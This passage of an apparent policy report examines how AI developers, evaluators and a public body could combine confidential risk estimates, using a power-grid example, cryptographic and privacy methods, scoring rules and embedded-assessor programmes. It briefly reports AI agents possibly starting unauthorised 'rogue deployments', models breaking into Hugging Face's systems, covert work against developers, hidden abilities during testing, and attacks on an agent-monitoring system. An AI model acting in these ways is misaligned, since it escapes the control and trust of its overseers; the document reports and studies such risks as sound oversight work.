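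The same OpenAI document uses a different baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, uses the same date. A rival's new model therefore can't change whether OpenAI's model crosses this threshold, but it can change which safeguards OpenAI requires.

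Google's September 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Meta's February 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If either of two models would be enough to cause the catastrophe, neither counts as critical under that test. Google has since issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Meta has issued its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

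These policies add another kind of arrow, from one developer's safeguards to another's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If two developers respond to each other, the arrows form a loop. The usual solution is a separate variable for each period, so that one developer's safeguards this quarter depend on the other's safeguards last quarter.

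### Why marginal figures can't be combined

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts measuring risk against a fixed historical baseline with measuring what a model adds to the risk already present. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly separates a pre-AI baseline, which might include only the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

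For two models that would each add 0.0024 alone, the choice makes a large difference:

| True joint addition | Sum of figures measured against a world without either model | Sum of figures measured against a world with the other model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0024 | 0.0048 | 0 |
| 0.0036 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 |
| 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |

In the first row, each developer can correctly report that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. The marginal figures sum to zero, although the two models together add 0.0024. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable.

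Marginal figures add up to the right total if the developers agree on an order. The first developer measures its model against a world with neither model, and the second measures its own against a world with only the first. In the top row, they would report 0.0024 and 0. Reversing the order would swap these figures without changing the total, so a developer's figure doesn't measure its responsibility. All the figures must also come from one set of beliefs about the attackers and both models. Otherwise, the first developer's figure would depend on its own opinion of its model, while the second developer's figure would depend on a different opinion of that same model.

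Developers may find it hard to form that opinion. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer often can't see a competitor's safeguards and can struggle to judge even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A developer that overestimates the abilities of a rival's model, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will think it can safely relax its own safeguards.

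A moving baseline can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each of fourteen releases raises the risk by 5% over the previous level, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the total risk nearly doubles. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* objects that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. That rule can divide a known total equally, but it can't be used to estimate the total or what would happen if one developer withdrew.

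### A possible division of ownership

Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance. That could work for each model separately, but when the risks are added up, no one would be responsible for the variables that all the developers share. The following division of responsibilities is a proposal for filling that gap.

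| Owner | Variables | What the owner sends |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | How often a determined user gets past its safeguards | Mean and second moment for each of its release options |
| Outside evaluators, working as one team | Which models have the ability | A probability for every combination of capable and incapable models |
| A public body | Number of attackers, their choice of model, the grid's defences and the chance of a blackout | Probabilities of each choice of model and of a blackout, with and without a model's help |

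The evaluators would own the variables for all the models' abilities because no single developer owns the link between them. They would have to test every model against the same definition. METR's access to four companies' internal models suggests that one evaluator can sometimes do this. The public body would own the variables for the attackers and the grid because it can combine intelligence about hostile groups with knowledge of how operators defend themselves. It could also act as coordinator.

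With two models that have the same unknown chance of the ability, the evaluators would send 0.13 for both capable, 0.34 for exactly one and 0.53 for neither. Each developer would send a mean of 0.20 for its safeguards. Suppose the public body thinks attackers would try every capable model, and that the two sets of safeguards fail independently. The chance that attackers get help is

0.34 × 0.20 + 0.13 × (1 − 0.80²) = 0.115

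The models then add 0.04 × 0.115 = 0.0046, and the overall score is 0.0146. If attackers would try only one capable model, the chance of getting help falls to 0.094 and the score to 0.0138. This lowers the expected loss by $8 million, but the difference depends entirely on whether attackers would try more than one capable model, which no developer is in a position to judge.

This calculation assumes that the two developers' safeguards fail independently, but a trick that gets past one company's filters may also work on another's. The proposal doesn't yet specify who would be responsible for modeling this dependence. The evaluators are the natural choice, but they would need to run the same attacks against every developer's safeguards.

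The proposal also leaves open which models count. Models from developers that report nothing still affect the total, as do older models that anyone can download. Either the public body would have to estimate these models' safeguards and the evaluators would have to estimate their abilities, or the group would have to include the models in the baseline. In that case the group would have to date the baseline, because a 2021 baseline and one from last month would give different totals from the same reports.

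The decision itself may be the hardest thing to define, because each developer chooses only its own release option and nobody chooses the combination. With three options each, two developers have nine combinations to compare and five have 243. Each developer may count its own lost sales but not the full harm a blackout would do to the public. Competing developers haven't made the agreements that the theory requires, and secrecy and competition law may limit what they can agree on. Without those agreements, the public body could still calculate the probability of a blackout for any combination it specified, but it would need its own measure of loss to recommend one.

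## Confidential, self-interested and unverifiable reports

Smith and colleagues wrote for panels that cooperate, defer to the panel responsible for each variable and can explain their figures when asked. A panel on food production and one on children's health have little reason to mislead each other. In AI, a safeguards team may work for a company that wants to release its model on time, and an outside evaluator may have signed a contract that limits what it can disclose.

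### What a published score gives away

Sending summaries instead of data only partly protects the teams' secrets. Suppose the developer publishes its score of 0.0124. Every team knows the formula, so if the capability and threat teams compare notes, they can solve for the safeguards team's mean:

b = (0.0124 − 0.01) ÷ (0.04 × 0.30) = 0.20

Rounding the published score to 0.012 helps a little to hide b, because the two teams could then work out only that b was between about 0.13 and 0.21. Rounding to the nearest 1% would hide b much better, but the present safeguards (0.0124) and the stricter ones (0.0106) would then appear equally risky.

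If the developer publishes both scores, outsiders who know that the risk without the model is 0.01 can subtract it from each score. They will find that the model adds 0.0024 with the current safeguards and 0.0006 with the stricter ones. From this they can infer, without any team's help, that the stricter safeguards would stop three-quarters of the users who now get through.

Repeated updates reveal more than a single report. The safeguards team's mean of 0.20 doesn't show that the team is torn between 0.05 and 0.35. Suppose the team runs two trials on tasks the model can certainly do, the safeguards hold both times, and the team sends a new mean after each trial, first 0.172, then 0.146. Under Bayes' rule, the drop after the first trial equals the original variance divided by one minus the original mean. An observer who knows about the trials can get the variance from the first drop, then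 the third moment from the second. If the observer also knows that the team has two cases in mind, the mean, variance and third moment are enough to recover both 0.05 and 0.35.

The timing of publication can also reveal individual results. A single bypass would raise the team's mean to 0.3125 and the score to 0.0138. If the developer published that score the same day, attackers would learn that someone had just found a bypass. Publishing on fixed dates, after many trials, makes individual results harder to pick out, but the score will sometimes be out of date.

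### Computing the score without showing the figures

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from private numbers without revealing them. Here, a standard version for three teams multiplies the means of a and b, written as 30 and 20 hundredths. All the arithmetic keeps only the last three digits.

1. The capability team splits 30 into three pieces: 412, 871 and 747. It picks the first two at random and chooses the last so that the total, 2,030, ends in 030. The safeguards team splits 20 into 655, 198 and 167, which add up to 1,020.
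2. Each team receives two of the three pieces of any number that isn't its own. The missing piece could be anything from 000 to 999, so the other two give no clue to the number.
3. Multiplying the two sums out gives nine smaller products, such as 412 × 655. For each product, at least one team holds both pieces. The teams take three products each and add them up, and their results end in 941, 821 and 838.
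4. These add up to 2,600, which ends in 600. That is 600 ten-thousandths, or 0.06, the product of the two means.

The teams shouldn't announce the 0.06, because the capability team could divide it by 0.30. Instead, they treat 941, 821 and 838 as the pieces of a new hidden number. They multiply it by the threat team's 0.04 using the same steps, then add 0.01 and reveal only the final score. A real system would keep many more digits and add random numbers that cancel out, so that the intermediate results revealed nothing.

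This removes the need for a coordinator who sees every report, but any two teams could still reconstruct the third team's figure by pooling their pieces or, as before, by solving for it from the published score. To limit this, the teams could compute both expected losses in secret and reveal only which option is better. An observer would then learn that the stricter safeguards have the lower expected loss, but not by how much.

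However, other teams can't question a figure they can't see. If the safeguards team enters 0.02 instead of 0.20, by mistake or on purpose, the calculation will run without an error and give the wrong score.

Secure hardware can do a similar job. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, without seeing the model's weights. The prompts and weights entered an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can prove which code it is running. Both sides had approved the code in advance. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, and it gave Google a confidential report without publishing a safety score. An enclave could also run the risk formula, although AVERI's trial didn't test this.

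### Adding noise to a risk near 1%

Differential privacy adds random noise to a published number to limit what it reveals about any one team's report. With privacy parameter ε (epsilon), changing one team's report multiplies the probability of any published result by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 this factor is at most about 2.7, so the published number is only weak evidence about any one report.

The usual method adds noise with an average size of

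(largest change one report could make to the score) ÷ ε

If the threat team's figures are public and the other two teams can each report anything from 0 to 1, one report could change the score by up to 0.04. The group could reduce this to 0.007 by agreeing beforehand to cap a at 0.5 and b at 0.35.

| Allowed reports | ε | Average noise in the score | Average noise in the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
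| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.04 | $400 million |
| a up to 0.5, b up to 0.35 | 1 | 0.007 | $70 million |
| a up to 0.5, b up to 0.35 | 29 | 0.00024 | $2.4 million |

In the first row, the noise is about three times the whole score, and the published risk would be below zero 37% of the time. In the second row, the noise is still far larger than the $6 million difference between the present safeguards and the stricter ones. The last row is accurate enough to be useful but provides no meaningful privacy, because changing one report could make a result more than a trillion times as likely.

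Differential privacy works well when each secret is a small part of a large total. With only three teams, each report affects the result too much for it to work well, but it could still protect individual tests. If the safeguards team measured its bypass rate in 1,000 attempts, adding noise with an average magnitude of 0.001 would hide whether any particular attempt succeeded (at ε = 1). That would change the expected loss by only about $120,000. The protection weakens with each release because the ε values add up, so ten releases at ε = 1 give a total of 10.

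### How far one team can move the score

The formula doesn't distinguish an honest report from a convenient one. This is what happens when one team halves or doubles its figures and the others report honestly:

| Team | Score if it halves its figures | Score if it doubles them |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.0112 | 0.0148 |
| Safeguards | 0.0112 | 0.0148 |
| Threat | 0.0062 | 0.0248 |

The threat team has the most influence over the score because it also supplies the 0.01 baseline. But a team can change the decision without halving any of its numbers. If the safeguards team reports less than 0.15 instead of 0.20, the present safeguards appear cheaper than the stricter ones. The same happens if it honestly reports 0.20 but claims that more than 10% of users, rather than 5%, would get past the stricter safeguards.

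Small distortions also multiply. If the capability, safeguards and threat teams each understate their part of the model's added risk by a fifth, the estimate of that added risk falls by almost half, from $24 million to about $12 million. This too makes the present safeguards appear better.

An evaluator that needs continued access to a company has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour, even if nobody asks it for a lower number. In its account of the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices do not mean that it skewed an estimate.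 An evaluator that wants stricter rules might instead be tempted to treat doubtful cases as evidence of higher risk.

A coordinator that expects teams to understate risk could raise every low report by a quarter. This would overstate the risk when teams were honest, and teams that knew about the correction could understate risk even more.

### Paying for accurate reports

A proper scoring rule is a system of payments or fines under which a team does best, on average, by reporting what it really believes. Take a fine of $1 million × (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the team's real belief is q, its expected fine is

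$1 million × [q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²]

The team can't change the first term. The second term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q, so it is the expected penalty for lying.

For rare events, the expected penalty for misreporting is tiny. Suppose the safeguards team reports 0.14 instead of 0.20, which lowers the risk score from 0.0124 to about 0.0117 and saves the developer the $12 million cost of the stricter safeguards. The coordinator could base a fine on whether a blackout happens or on the results of staged attempts to get past the safeguards.

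| Event used to set the fine | Expected cost of the lie |
|---|---|
| A blackout within the year | $0.52 |
| One staged bypass attempt | $3,600 |
| One hundred staged attempts | $360,000 |

A logarithmic rule, which fines a team more heavily for giving a low probability to something that then happens, raises the first figure only to about $22. Waiting longer doesn't help much either, because ten years without a blackout have a probability of 88% under the honest score and 89% under the false one. The coordinator also sees results only for the option the developer chooses, and a company that had caused a disaster might be unable to pay.

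Staged attempts are much better if someone other than the safeguards team runs them. They still don't outweigh a $12 million saving at these stakes, but $360,000 could matter to an evaluator with no interest in the release. But after a hundred attempts, the coordinator could learn more from the results than from the original report.

A team that lies is hard to catch. The honest mean of 0.20 comes from giving equal weight to 0.05 and 0.35, but a team could defend 0.14 by saying it gives 70% of the weight to the lower rate. Trials can show which rate is right, but not what the team believed beforehand. The coordinator would need either a record of many past reports, to detect a pattern of low figures, or someone who could examine the team's evidence and ask why it chose 70%.

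### What embedded assessors can see and publish

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors do some of this from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two earlier attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

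Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The access is meant to let METR examine safety evidence that Anthropic can't make public, then publish its own conclusions. Six METR employees work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

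METR published another review in October under older, stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic asked for minor changes but made no redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

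| Assessor at OpenAI | Scope | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a test of its monitoring is also planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
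| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI can request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

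These arrangements allow more questions than a written report does, but not every question. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

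NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that the assessments are narrow in scope and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

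For the grid example, the assessments are limited more by their scope than by access. OpenAI's first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use. They could reveal whether a model hides its abilities from testers, which would help explain an error in *a*, but they aren't designed to estimate how often a hostile outsider would get past the safeguards.

### Conclusions without the evidence

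An assessor can see evidence that it isn't free to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

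A coordinator outside the company would then have to trust METR's interpretation instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is more independent, but the coordinator still can't examine the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators state whether the redactions matter to their conclusions. METR's statement did this, so readers know that most of the best evidence is missing.

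Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies' current claims are too vague for this. She wants assessors to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. Combining summaries would satisfy part of Apollo's proposal, since a bypass rate with an agreed definition is a specific claim. But reporting a figure of 0.20 without its evidence is what Cotra wants to avoid.

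### Assessors whose job is to disagree

An independent assessor can't promise to defer to the team that owns a variable, because its purpose is to find out whether the developer is wrong.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the network had a variable for crossing that threshold, and Anthropic owned it, METR would have to use a figure it had publicly questioned.

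The group could make METR the owner, or treat the two judgements as evidence about the same variable and combine them. Either would work mathematically. But a developer might not agree to be bound by an assessor's figure, and without that agreement the whole group can't accept the score.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluation, wants such disagreements disclosed. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. The letter would limit non-disclosure agreements and allow only time-limited redactions. A coordinator needs at least this much disclosure to know that there is a dispute behind a single reported mean.

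### Combining findings across companies

The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI each cover one company. The closest to a combined assessment is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which drew on confidential material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also used published literature, METR's tests of public models, and an exercise in which METR attacked a company's defences from inside.

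METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report, which did not need their approval. The public report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them highly robust.

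This shows that one assessor can hold several rivals' secrets and publish a joint conclusion, but not that the companies' figures can be combined into a score. METR's summary gives no probabilities, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and left. A total based on such reports could be too low, because the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to leave.

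Contracts can prevent evaluators from combining their results. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 defined confidential information to include an assessor's own work on unreleased models. The assessor could use this information only to perform services for OpenAI, and needed written approval before publishing. Under those terms, an evaluator with figures for OpenAI's unreleased model and a rival's couldn't put both into a government's calculation without permission. The excerpts are illustrative, and the 2026 agreements have different publication terms. A group that wants a combined score should ask for an explicit right to pass agreed summaries to a named coordinator.

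Evaluators would also need to report comparable results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for this and sets out disclosure principles for developers, outside evaluators, governments and independent researchers.

### Competition law

For a single developer and its evaluators, competition law is mostly a side issue. It becomes a serious one when rivals exchange figures.

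On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

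The complaint is only an allegation, and it concerns public statements rather than exchanged data, but it shows which parts of a shared risk calculation would attract legal attention. In the grid example, one of the developer's options is to delay release by six months. If two rivals shared figures for their release options and both then delayed, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to restrict supply. Figures about the safeguards on released models would reveal less about future plans.

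Older US guidance suggests what a safer exchange might look like. In 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge health care providers for exchanging price and cost data if a third party collected it and it was more than three months old. Each statistic also had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and nobody could be able to identify an individual provider's figures. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so it no longer offers protection.

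The frontier developers would struggle to meet these conditions anyway. With only two contributors, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A risk score for next month's release also can't rely on three-month-old data.

Cotra reports that competitors find it "very tough socially and legally" to share detailed information privately, and that an attempt at a private programme for sharing evidence proved very difficult. She proposes publishing the evidence, but that doesn't work for a list of successful attacks. Alternatively, each developer could report separately to a coordinator, see none of the others' figures and make its own release decision. A legal duty to report would probably make this safer than a voluntary agreement, because the developers would be complying with the law rather than with one another's wishes. Regulators would still need to specify which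 figures the coordinator could return to the developers.

### Who could coordinate

A coordinator has to receive the summaries, protect them and decide whether to believe them. No existing body can do all of this for several developers.

| Candidate | What it could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's oversight committee | The company's own evidence and unredacted assessments | Rivals' models or government intelligence about attackers |
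| A nonprofit evaluator | Test results, by repeating them, at every company that gives it access | Evidence a company withholds, or a threat team's secret sources |
| A public body | Intelligence about attackers, and whatever evidence the law lets it demand | A developer's internal records, without legal powers and technical staff |
| A cryptographic protocol or enclave | That the agreed formula ran correctly | Whether the reports were honest |

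OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example of the first kind. It will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and assessors can appeal to it when they disagree with OpenAI about access. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that a member testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. The group also doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit provides enough independent oversight. Such a committee could coordinate one company's score, but rivals would be unlikely to send it their figures.

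METR is the strongest nonprofit candidate, since it has already worked with four developers' confidential material. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR can't force a company to take part, and it would become a more valuable target for theft as it collected more companies' figures. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May others tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

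A public body is best placed to coordinate across developers because it could combine their reports with intelligence about attackers and, with the right law, require developers to take part. Existing law doesn't require this everywhere. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the audit covers compliance with the law and doesn't have to produce a risk figure.

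The public body could receive each developer's summaries, have an embedded evaluator examine the evidence behind them, and use an enclave to keep its own staff from seeing figures they didn't need. The evaluator would need permission to tell the public body whether the evidence supports each figure, what range the evaluator would have given, and whether the developer withheld anything important. With b at 0.20, for example, the public body would want to know if the evaluator thought 0.35 was just as plausible, even if the evaluator couldn't disclose the attack that had changed its mind.

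## Checking the score, and what working systems have shown

Suppose the coordinator has received honest summaries, combined them correctly and published a score of 0.0124. Anyone who has to act on it should ask how much it depends on each team's figures, how the teams' earlier forecasts turned out, and how it compares with end-to-end results that the coordinator kept out of the calculation. They should also see a record of every assumption behind the score.

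These checks are needed because a coherent score can still be wrong. If the threat team's probabilities were all twice as high as they should be, the score would still be coherent, but it would be 0.0124 instead of 0.0062.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adapts several tests of Bayesian networks to AI risk. The first three check whether the arrows match the way attacks unfold, whether specialists consider the network a fair picture of the problem, and whether it leaves out important variables. The last two check whether its results agree with other measures of risk, such as staged attacks, and whether it would have predicted new incidents from earlier data. Only these last two compare the network's probabilities with anything outside it.

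### Sensitivity of the score and of the decision

The coordinator can vary one figure at a time across the range that the team supplying it considers plausible. The threat team has treated its figures as exact until now, but suppose it gives ranges too. The table compares the present safeguards with the stricter ones at their original cost of $12 million.

| Figure | Plausible range | Score with present safeguards | When the present safeguards become the better choice |
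|---|---|---|---|
| a, the chance that the model is capable | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0108 to 0.0140 | Below 0.20 |
| b, the chance of a bypass if it is capable | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.0106 to 0.0142 | Below 0.15 |
| Chance of a blackout without the model's help | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.0074 to 0.0224 | Never |
| What the model's help adds to that chance | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.0112 to 0.0136 | Below 0.027 |

The baseline chance of a blackout, without the model's help, affects the score most, but it can't change the choice of safeguards, because attackers who don't need the model do the same harm under either option. The developer should therefore spend its money on better estimates of the other three figures. A government deciding how much to spend on defending the grid would have more use for a better estimate of the baseline.

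Varying one figure at a time can miss a reversal. Suppose a is 0.22 and b is 0.18. Each is above its own threshold in the table, but with both values the stricter safeguards would prevent only $11.4 million of expected loss, less than they cost.

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the variables keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the figures. A stable order shows that the conclusions don't depend on one person's guess, but the network could still be wrong, since all the experts may share a mistake.

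### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no such record, because the catastrophes they cover have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them.

The teams can still forecast smaller events. The capability team could predict whether the next model will solve a held-back exercise, and the safeguards team could predict whether testers will find a bypass within a month. Each team has to record its forecast before the result is known. If a team gives 50 unrelated events a probability of 20% each, about 10 should happen. But even if 20% is correct for every event, the number that happen would range from 5 to 15 about 95% of the time. If the correct probability were 30%, the average would be 15, so 50 forecasts might not reveal the team's error.

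Controlled trials can test single steps in a risk model. Researchers already give novice hackers a challenge with and without an AI model and measure the difference in how well they do. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing such results with the risk model's estimate for that step before using the results to update it.

End-to-end trials test several steps together, provided the coordinator predicts the results from the teams' full distributions. Under the teams' original beliefs, the chance of six or more successes in twenty trials was about 3%. A coordinator who knew only the average success rate of 0.06 would calculate a chance of about 0.1%, and might reject a good network after a moderately unusual result. Trials used to adjust the network can't also test it, so the next check needs new ones.

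### A record of every assumption

The evidence log shows which results each team has used, but a reader also needs a list of what the teams assumed where they had no results. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it, so that they know what to recheck when something changes. Most participants in their workshop wanted new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, to trigger updates. A fixed schedule alone could leave a score out of date for months or prompt a review when nothing had changed.

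For the grid, the capability team would record its assumption that new tools are equally likely to add a little or a lot, and a major release of such tools would trigger a review. The safeguards team would record why it thinks its testers are as skilled as real attackers. Some assumptions belong to the whole group, including the missing arrows, the independence of a and b, and the decision to ignore blackouts below the agreed size. These may be the hardest to spot, because they don't appear as numbers in any team's report.

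### The UK food-security system

Barons and colleagues applied the method to household food security in the UK. Their network has 16 variables divided among nine panels: household income, food costs, employment and benefits, cost of living, food supply, oil and energy, demography, weather, and the economy. Experts confirmed the structure, but Barons and colleagues wrote all the panels' equations themselves and estimated them from public statistics, so no part was privately held.

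The data are yearly figures from 2008 to 2018. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, with weights that can drift from year to year. For example, national output affects the price of oil, which affects energy prices, which affect the cost of food.

Food costs and household income then determine two outcomes, health and education. Barons and colleagues measured health by the number of hospital admissions with a malnutrition diagnosis. They measured education by the percentage of pupils in the last stage of compulsory schooling whom the government classes as disadvantaged, mostly because they have been eligible for free school meals. The government widened that classification in 2015, partway through the period the data cover. Barons and colleagues gave the two outcomes equal weight, dropped social unrest because they had no data on it, and left the cost of each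 policy for decision-makers to discuss separately.

They compared five scenarios, which they call policies:

| Scenario | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.2400 |
| Food costs rise by 25%, for example after a no-deal Brexit | 0.2808 |
| Food costs fall by 25%, for example through subsidies | 0.2091 |
| Food costs fall by 15% and household income rises by 15% | 0.2232 |
| An agricultural policy lowers the output of food production by 25% | 0.2161 |

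The first three scores move in the expected direction, but the other two need explaining. Linear interpolation between the scores for no change and for a 25% fall in food costs suggests that a 15% fall alone would score about 0.221. Adding a 15% rise in income therefore appears to make the score slightly worse, although the fitted equations link higher income to less malnutrition. This may be because cheaper food already raises household income in this network by lowering the cost of living, and fixing the rise at 15% overrides a larger one.

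The agricultural result is also odd, because producing a quarter less food appears to improve food security. Barons and colleagues describe the output variable as "related to prices". If the policy lowers producers' prices, the result makes sense, but if it lowers the quantity of food, the equation may be wrong.

A sensitivity check would turn up another problem. The weather panel reports the number of frosty days, but frost doesn't appear in any other variable's equation, so nothing the panel reported could change the score.

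Barons and colleagues demonstrated the system's forecasts but did not report testing them on held-out years. Their charts show how closely the equations fit the years used to estimate them. A close fit is weak evidence because there are only eleven yearly observations, and the equation for household income alone has five weights that can change over time. A simple test would estimate the equations on data from 2008 to 2015, forecast the next three years, and check whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming no change.

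They call the system a proof of concept. It shows that a network divided among nine panels can produce a score for each policy, but not that nine real panels would agree on its structure or send usable summaries.

### Nine networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks

In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues built nine Bayesian networks, each for a different kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Every network has the same outline:

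yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 objectives, or "tactics", such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They kept only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. The estimators judged how likely each tactic was to succeed if the one before it had succeeded, and the team multiplied these probabilities.

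They first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, mostly from public reports by security companies and government agencies. An expert reviewed each network. They then linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, either Cybench, the set of security puzzles from the malware pilot, or BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each factor, they asked what its value would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.

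Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well attackers could encrypt a victim's files, but they note that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark.

The networks also assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities. They have no equivalent of b in the grid example, so they can't show what better safeguards would achieve. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could already get past them. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

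### People and language models as estimators

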